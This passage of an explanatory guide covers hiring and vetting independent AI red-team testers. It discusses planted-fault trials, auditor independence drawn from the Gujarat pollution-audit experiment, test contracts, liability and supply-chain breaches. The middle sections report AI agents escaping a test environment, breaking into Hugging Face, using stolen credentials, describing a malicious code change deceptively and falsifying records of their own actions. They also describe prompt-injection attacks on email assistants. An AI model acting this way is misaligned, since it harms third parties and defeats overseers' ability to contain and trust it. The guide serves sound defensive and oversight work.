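5. Divide the price by the promised hours. If the answer is far below what a skilled person earns, ask which parts a person will do.
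6. Call two past clients and ask what the tester missed.
7. If the startup needs the audit to comply with California law after 1 January 2029, check the tester's registration number.
8. Give the tester a one-day trial on a system with planted faults.

The trial gives the strongest evidence because it measures skill directly. The staff copy the assistant, fill it with made-up emails and plant five faults. A hidden instruction in an email might make the assistant forward an invoice to a stranger. A calendar invitation might change its answers, and an attack in German might get past a filter that works in English. One user might be able to open another's mail by changing a number, much as the researchers did at Paradox.ai. The fifth fault could work only one time in ten, to test whether the tester repeats failed attacks. The staff should also count false alarms, since a tester could catch all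 five faults without any skill by reporting everything as a fault.

Suppose half of all testers are good, with an 80% chance of finding each fault, and the rest are poor, with a 30% chance. Assuming that finding one fault doesn't change the chance of finding another, the table shows how well each of two pass marks would separate the good testers from the poor ones.

| Pass mark | Good testers who pass | Poor testers who pass | Share of passing testers who are good |
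|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 faults | 94% | 16% | 85% |
| 4 of 5 faults | 74% | 3% | 96% |

In the earlier example, a founder who could not tell good testers from bad ones should have paid at most $11,000 for a report. If 96% of the testers who pass are good, their reports are worth about $19,300 on average, so a thorough tester who charges $15,000 is worth hiring. The stricter mark also rejects a quarter of good testers, so a startup with only two candidates might give one who finds three faults a chance to explain how they searched.

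The startup can make the trial the first day of the ten-day contract, with a right to cancel if the tester fails. A failure would cost it $1,500 for that day, plus perhaps two days of staff time ($1,600) to plant the faults. It can reuse the faults to test the next candidate. The contract should name the people who take the trial and require them to do the other nine days of work. Before those nine days begin, the staff must make sure that none of the planted faults is in the real product.

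## Checking whether an outside tester is independent

A tester who finds all five planted faults has shown skill, but may still play down a real fault to please the paying firm. The tester can do this without lying, by spending most of the ten days on parts of the product that are probably sound, calling a serious fault "moderate", or leaving a doubtful result out of the summary. A bank that reads the report cannot see these choices, so it needs to know what the tester would lose by reporting bad news.

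### How a tester can depend on the firm it tests

The most obvious tie between a tester and its client is the fee. If the email startup pays half of the $15,000 only after it accepts the report, it can withhold $7,500 until the tester softens the wording. A flat fee, due whatever the result, removes this pressure, but the tester may still soften the report to win repeat work. Suppose the tester makes $3,000 profit on each yearly test and thinks there is a 50% chance that a harsh report would lose it the next three years' work. The expected loss is $4,500, more than the profit on the current job.

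A tester with 100 clients can do without one of them, so a 12-person startup has little power over it. The same tester may depend much more on the company that makes the startup's base model. That company might be the tester's largest client, give it free computing, or control the accounts it needs for its work. The tester could therefore report the startup's own mistakes frankly and still hesitate to blame the model.

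Companies can also punish testers by withdrawing access. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers AI auditors face.

Investment and careers create subtler ties. A tester who owns shares in the startup gains if the bank signs. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may avoid embarrassing it, and one who used to work there may judge a former colleague's work or their own.

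A startup that controls which test reports are published can mislead customers even when every tester is honest. Suppose the assistant has a serious fault that each tester has a 40% chance of missing. If the startup hires three testers, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The startup can then show the bank only a report from a tester who missed the fault.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

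The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they check comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

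The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet an audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, should have cost about $800, and plants paid about $480 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

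The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of being paid by the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
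- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under the old system, to check how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention.

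The new system cut false readings of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned at random and paid from the pool. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms taking the new jobs.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

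Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but there was no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements.

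### What would carry over to AI testing

AI testing has the same basic conflict of interest as pollution auditing, since developers usually choose and pay their own testers. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the firm being audited hired its auditor directly. But they caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI testing differs from pollution auditing in several important ways.

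Back-checks are harder, because two good red teams may find different faults in the same product. A second tester could expose invented results by repeating the attacks listed in a report, but this would not reveal that the first tester had hardly searched. Whoever oversees the testing could detect that by hiding faults in some products without telling the tester. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it.

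Random assignment is also harder in AI testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. AI testing has fewer proven firms, and a tester may need days to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

The most polluting plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. No regulator will punish the email startup for a bad red-team report, but the hospital group can refuse to renew its contract. If customers never act on the reports, more honest testing may do little for safety.

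### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced several of these ties when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. METR's standard policy allows it to use such credits.

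OpenAI set the dates that METR's inquiry could cover, and the two agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were good enough. METR was free to describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

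METR is unusually frank about the pressure it felt. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The free credits also influenced the method. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most extremely long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch the model lying, but cannot rule it out. METR could have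 used another company's model to check a sample, though OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

The published findings were still bad for OpenAI. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and some had practised falsifying the records of their own actions. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided more, including most of the transcripts. So there is no sign that OpenAI's help changed METR's answers to the seven questions. OpenAI's influence over the choice of questions had a clearer effect, because customers cannot learn from this inquiry whether the safeguards work.

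On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash. If companies won't agree to that, they argued, lawmakers should consider making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

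*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) connects the credits to SB 813, the California law on designating independent verification organizations. When the state writes its criteria for independence, it will have to decide whether free credits count as a financial tie. Banning free credits would remove one source of influence, but it could prevent non-profits from working at this scale unless someone else paid for the computing.

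### When a tester's owner has an interest in the result

Ownership can create a conflict of interest that doesn't appear in any single contract. For example, OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. A startup that uses Promptfoo can at least compare the results with those of a second tool, but it can't check a human tester's private judgment this way.

Security companies have bought AI testing firms too. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. Owners like these sell products that protect AI systems, so they may gain when their testers find faults those products would fix. This could lead testers to exaggerate faults rather than hide them. The email startup has reason to be suspicious if every fault in a report has the same remedy and the tester's owner sells it.

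A small customer can't easily check a promise by a testing firm's owner not to interfere with the testers. It is more useful to ask who can change a report before the customer sees it, and whether the testers' bonuses depend on sales of the owner's other products.

### Testers that depend on a government

A government tester needs money and permission from politicians, even though it doesn't need fees from developers. The US centre that tests advanced models is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing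 its research. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

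Neither story gives an example of anyone changing a test result. The new reporting arrangement may not be why the centre stopped publishing its reports, because Congress was already asking about that in August. But while the reports stay private, outsiders can't check whether politics has affected them. The email startup also has one fewer public source to consult when choosing a base model.

### Comparing the remedies

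*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

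| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Customers can allow for a tie when they read the report | The tie itself | The startup and its tester |
| Flat fee, due whatever the result | Pressure over the current report | The hope of repeat work | The startup |
| Report sent straight to customers | Buried or softened reports | Narrow questions | The startup and its customers |
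| Rotation | Testers who grow too close to a client | The value of a lenient reputation | The startup |
| Cooling-off periods | Testers hoping for a job with the client | Ties through fees | Testers, an industry body or a law |
| Pooled payment | The client's control over the money | Shopping for a lenient tester, if clients still choose | An industry body or a law |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient tester | Careless work | One large customer, an industry body or a law |
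| Back-checks | Invented results and, with planted faults, lazy searches | Faults that both testers miss | The startup on a small scale; otherwise an industry body or a law |

Disclosing a conflict of interest costs little, but a bank that learns of one still has only the one report to rely on. Rotating testers looks weak on its own, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were filing false pollution readings. Rotation also means paying each new tester to learn the product.

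Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes pooled payment for AI testing. Frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first contribution coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to complement developers' internal ones "where appropriate". In Gujarat, the plants did not control the money or choose who tested them. An AI fund would weaken the link between one company and its tester, but if the companies that paid into it also chose the testers, testers would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

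### What the email startup can do without a new law

The startup can copy parts of the Gujarat system through its contracts. It finds three testers who pass the competence checks and lets the hospital group choose one. It pays half the flat fee at the start and half on delivery, whatever the report concludes. The tester sends the report to the hospital group and the bank 30 days after the startup receives it, so the startup has time to fix the worst faults before more people learn about them. The startup can correct factual errors and attach a reply, but cannot edit the conclusions.

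The startup also gives customers a list of every outside test it has ordered in the past two years, so it can't hide a bad result. The tester declares any money, free computing or shares it has received from the startup or the maker of the base model. For another $1,500, a second tester can spend a day repeating a sample of the attacks, including some the first tester recorded as failures.

A group of startups could go further by pooling their money. Suppose 20 startups backed by the same accelerator each pay $16,500, 10% more than the price of a test alone, into a pool that the accelerator doesn't control. The $330,000 would buy a $15,000 test for each startup, plus five-day repeat tests of four of them at $7,500 each. The pool's manager would assign the testers and choose at random which tests to repeat. If a tester did ten careless tests a year under this scheme, and each had a 20% chance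 of being repeated, the chance of at least one repeat would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A startup that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary pool and hire its own tester. Large customers could discourage this by accepting only reports from the pool. Otherwise, a law would be needed to make firms join. A law would probably also be needed to protect testers from retaliation or to give investigators access after a serious incident. Even a legal duty needs enforcement. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that they needed an audit, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits.

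## Running an outside test and judging its report

After choosing a tester, the email startup has to agree on a contract, whose terms determine how much the tester can learn in ten days and who pays if the test causes harm.

### Scope, legal protection and the right to publish

The scope is the list of things the tester may attack. For the email startup, it should include the assistant, the login page, and the mail and calendar connections that bring in text from strangers. If the contract mentions only "the AI model", the tester could spend all ten days on jailbreaks and never send the assistant a malicious email. The contract should also name what is off limits, such as real customers' accounts.

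The startup can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to someone else. A tester who sends hostile prompts to the rented model is using the provider's computers, so the startup should first check that the provider's terms allow this, or get written permission.

American testers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Kumar describe a working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal protection for people who red-team AI systems in good faith, partly because it was unclear how the CFAA applies to systems like ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbors" that protect testers who follow established good practice but still let people harmed by a careless test claim compensation.

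A contract can provide some of this protection. The startup can promise not to sue a tester who stays within the scope, or who accidentally goes outside it and reports this at once. That promise doesn't bind the model's provider or a prosecutor.

The tester will see the startup's instructions and perhaps its code, so it should agree to keep them confidential. But the agreement should let the tester warn the base model's provider about faults in that model, since the startup can't repair them itself. It could also let the tester publish a description of each fault 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if the startup has fixed it. Without a deadline, the startup could keep a fault secret by never finishing the repair.

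### What a tester can learn with and without internal access

A tester who sees only the assistant's outputs can prove a fault exists by making an attack work, but failed attacks are harder to interpret. If 300 malicious emails fail, the model may have ignored their instructions, or a filter may have removed every email before the model read it. In the second case, the model could still follow malicious instructions in an email that gets past the filter.

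| Question about the email assistant | What outputs can show | What internal access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Can a malicious email make it leak mail? | Yes, if the tester finds one that works | Instructions and filter settings, which help the tester find weak points faster |
| Which safeguard stopped an attack? | Usually unclear | Logs that record each step |
| Can one customer open another's mail? | Sometimes, using two test accounts | The code that checks permissions |
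| Does the startup retest after every update? | No | Test records and interviews with staff |
| Does the base model contain a backdoor? | Only if the tester happens on the trigger | Weights and training data, which the startup doesn't have |

The startup can provide everything in the last column except the weights and training data. Doing so has little downside, and a tester who doesn't have to guess how the filters work can spend more of the ten days attacking them.

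In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes checking a developer's own tests from attacking the system by other methods. Repeating the developer's tests can expose scoring mistakes, or a model whose responses change greatly when a prompt is slightly reworded. Reading documents can reveal weak reasoning, but documents describe how a system should work, so a reader will miss faults that appear only when it runs.

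The email startup needs both kinds of work. After the one-day trial with planted faults, the tester might spend six days on its own attacks, one day repeating a sample of the startup's tests, and two days writing the report.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's live database and had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

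According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly identify its own models as the cause until 21 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations. The runs took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside tester. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected.

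The most serious incident exposed a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, malicious code from a test ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic concluded that the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. Stating more clearly which systems were in scope might also have helped. Both companies had skilled staff, so a small firm shouldn't assume that its tester has taken these precautions.

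An email test could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the tester invents a supplier called Northgate Office Supplies and an email address for it. If a real company owns that address, the assistant might send it 40 test invoices. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the name of a fictional target matched a real website. The tester can avoid emailing a real company by using addresses that end in ".example", which internet standards reserve for such purposes.

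### Who is liable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

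The CFAA could also apply, because one provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecutor or an injured company could argue that it is reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards while its test environment has any outside connection. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in. The argument's obvious weakness is that a developer who believed the test was sealed can say it never intended to access anyone's computer.

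Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards before acting on it, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. The email startup could write a one-page note allowing the tester to switch off the spam filter from Monday to Wednesday, because the test copy can't send mail to outside addresses.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which long predates AI agents. It is unclear when, if ever, recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

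Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Responsibility may also be split among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that adapted the agent and the user who gave it the task. If the agent was tested by an outside party, that tester may share responsibility too.

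The contract can settle how the startup and the tester share a loss, but it can't stop a third party who is harmed from suing either of them. Testers often want to limit their liability to the fee, which is $15,000 here. The startup could accept that limit for faults the tester misses, since no honest tester can promise to find everything. For harm the tester causes by going outside the agreed scope or mishandling data, the startup should ask for a higher limit backed by insurance.

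### Leaks through contractors

Anyone with access to a system can leak it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model without permission on the day in April that the company announced a limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor.

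Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* quotes a report that it was unclear which vendor was involved. So the case may show the danger of giving contractors access, but there is no public evidence that a tester was responsible.

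The breach at Mercor, a contractor that supplies data work to AI companies, is better established. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a tampered version of a widely used open-source library. The breach exposed personal data and perhaps details of how clients train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. Mercor was not acting as a tester, but a testing firm that holds many clients' code and records of their unfixed faults would also be an attractive target.

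David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, so thousands of people could probably use the model. The email startup needs to give only two or three people access, so it can control that access much more easily.

### Precautions for the email startup

Once the staff have removed the planted faults from the trial copy of the assistant, they can reuse it for the outside test. The copy holds only made-up emails, so the test doesn't expose customers' mail. It also means the startup doesn't need written authorisation from its German customers, which the GDPR would require before it gave their data to another contractor. The staff should check that the copy's settings match the live product's, or the tester may spend nine days on a version customers never use.

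The contract should include these precautions:

- The copy can exchange mail only with a list of test addresses. Before the test starts, one person from each firm tries to send a message to an outside address and confirms that it fails.
- Each tester gets a separate account that stops working on the last day.
- A named employee watches the logs during the test, and either firm can stop it with a phone call.
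- The account for the rented model has a daily spending limit, so that a runaway attack can't use up the year's computing budget overnight.
- If the test reaches another organisation's systems, whichever firm notices tells the other within 24 hours, and together they warn that organisation as soon as they have identified it.
- The tester deletes the startup's code, instructions and passwords within 30 days and confirms this in writing.

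The tester should keep its record of the attacks, because someone may later question the report or need to trace an accident. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that in both July disclosures, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else prompted it to. The firm also advises companies to ask for notice of incidents that begin at a vendor and reach them. The emails in the test are invented, so keeping the record shouldn't put customers' privacy at risk.

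### Reading the report

A buyer such as the hospital group should look first for the details that limit what the tester can conclude. The table compares vague answers with the kind the buyer should expect.

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tester attack? | "The AI system" | A copy of the assistant that could read mail and the calendar and send messages |
| Which version? | None given | Release 4.2, with the base model's version, the instructions and the filter settings |
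| How many attempts? | "Extensive testing" | 60 attacks, ten times each, with 20 successes |
| What did the tester leave out? | None given | The mobile app, attachments and attacks by a customer's own staff |
| When does the result expire? | "Valid for 12 months" | At the next change to the model, instructions, filters or permissions, or after six months if nothing changes |

The report should give the success rate of each attack as well as the total number of successes. Twenty successes in 600 attempts could come from two attacks that worked all ten times they were tried, or from 20 attacks that each worked once in ten tries. The startup can probably block two reliable attacks quickly, but 20 unreliable ones suggest a more general weakness. A tester who tried each attack only once would probably have missed most of the unreliable ones.

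The exclusions matter because a customer may depend on what the tester left out. If the hospital's staff read most of their mail on phones, a report that excludes the mobile app is of limited use to the hospital. The hospital should also check that the tests support the report's conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common mistake in reasoning about safety.

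*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions end. It also recommends that reports follow a standard structure and state their assurance level. If the startup's provider updates the base model a week after the test, the hospital should ask for a retest even though the report is recent.

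### How much a clean report proves

Suppose half of all email assistants have one serious fault and the rest have none. One tester finds 80% of serious faults and never reports one that isn't there. A weaker tester finds 30%. Both test the same 1,000 assistants.

| | Tester who finds 80% | Tester who finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty products caught | 400 | 150 |
| Faulty products with a clean report | 100 | 350 |
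| Sound products with a clean report | 500 | 500 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 100 of 600 (17%) | 350 of 850 (41%) |

Before the test, the hospital should have put the chance of a serious fault at 50%. A clean report from the better tester lowers that to about 17%. A clean report from the weaker tester lowers it only to about 41%, so the hospital learns little from it.

The result also depends on how common serious faults are. If only one in five products had one, the chance that a product still had a serious fault after a clean report would be about 5% with the better tester and 15% with the weaker one. Nobody has measured the share for email assistants, so the hospital has to guess. It could try several values and see whether any would change its decision.

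The trial with planted faults helps the hospital judge the other unknown, the tester's skill. If half of testers are of the better kind and the hospital can't tell which kind wrote the report, a clean report leaves a 31% chance of a serious fault. If the tester first found at least four of the five planted faults, there is a 96% chance that it is the better kind, and the chance of a serious fault after a clean report falls to 18%. The 18% is somewhat optimistic, because real faults may be harder to find than ones the startup's staff thought to plant.

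A second clean report from another tester who finds 80% of faults would lower the 17% to about 4% only if the two testers' mistakes were unrelated. Both may overlook the same unusual attack.

Clean reports also lose value over time. Suppose each update to the base model has a 10% chance of creating a serious fault in a sound product. After four updates without a retest, the chance of a serious fault rises from 17% to about 45%, nearly as high as before anyone tested the product.

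### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry along with the research literature. The exercises differed widely in their purpose, what the testers attacked, who did the work, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

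The usual reply is that red-teaming is meant to complement other checks, which is how the Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessments. It also finds faults the other checks miss, such as the Superhuman leak, but a few real discoveries don't show that the typical report is any good.

Some people in the field accept that red-teaming needs clearer standards. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible AI security projects. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and ran the environment in Anthropic's three incidents. The paper discloses that the company could profit from this recommendation, and independent reviewers checked for bias.

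The criticism applies mostly to what people claim after a test. Ten days of attacks can support a statement about one version of the email assistant and certain kinds of malicious email, but not a badge on the startup's website saying "red-teamed and safe". The hospital group can ask the startup which findings would have made it delay a release or switch off a feature. If the startup can't name any, the hospital group has good reason to suspect the test was mainly for show.

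## How a weakness at a small developer reaches other firms

As a customer, the hospital group can question the email startup about its testing. But a weak product can also harm people who have never heard of the firm that made it. This harm can spread in at least four ways: through stolen credentials, a compromised software package, an adapted model that others reuse, or an attack that works on several models. The first two have led to large breaches since 2025. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from experiments.

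### Stolen credentials that open customers' systems

An AI assistant usually connects to its customers' other software with OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one service use another without a password. The email startup holds at least one token for every mailbox it reads. A thief who copies the tokens can open those mailboxes directly. Asking users for a second login code won't stop the thief, because they already logged in when they approved the token.

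Attackers used this route in August 2025 against customers of Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to find sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, published findings from the security firm Mandiant in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, an attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and downloaded material. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud account and took customers' tokens.

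The tokens gave the thieves access to the records that Drift's customers kept in Salesforce, a system for managing sales and support. The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations.

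The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that would open more systems. According to Krebs on Security (2025), they also held tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

The attack could also have exposed keys belonging to companies that had never bought the Drift chatbot. The internet company Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 17 August the attacker copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare six days later. Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys into their support messages. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

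Nobody had to trick the chatbot, so a red team that spent weeks trying to jailbreak it would probably have missed the danger. Testers who examined the whole product might have checked what an intruder in the cloud account could take. The first failure is still unclear because, as CyberScoop noted, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account, and the company's later summary of the finished investigation doesn't either. The known steps in the attack all look like they relied on failures of ordinary security.

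Context.ai is a better example of a small developer than Salesloft, which says it has more than 5,000 customers. In June 2025, Context.ai launched an online workspace in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Trend Micro reports that password-stealing malware infected the company in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud account, hired investigators, warned one customer and closed the workspace. According to its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai learned only in April, partly from another company, that the intruder had probably also copied users' tokens.

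That other company was Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the workspace with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and used that to read settings that some Vercel customers had stored without marking them "sensitive". Developers often keep passwords and keys for other services in such settings.

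Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It describes the first group it found as a limited subset and a later group as small. It estimates that the theft at Context.ai could have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

Hostile prompts would not have revealed the malware at Context.ai. The inventory at the start of an in-house exercise might have limited the damage, because it would have led staff to ask why a tool for making documents and presentations needed such broad access. The email startup can't avoid holding tokens, but it can ask for permission to read and send mail without asking for access to files. It can also delete the tokens of customers who leave.

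### A compromised software package

Most software includes packages written by other people, which a company's computers download automatically. If an attacker adds malicious code to a popular package, that code runs inside every firm that installs the package.

LiteLLM is a free package, maintained by the startup BerriAI, that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers compromised it through one of its suppliers. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security faults. LiteLLM's staff ran Trivy when preparing new releases.

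In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer give three reasons why the tampered scanner, Trivy, could do so much damage. It ran in the same environment as the other release steps. That environment held long-lasting passwords for publishing new versions. LiteLLM also had not "pinned" Trivy to one exact version, so a newer one could replace it automatically.

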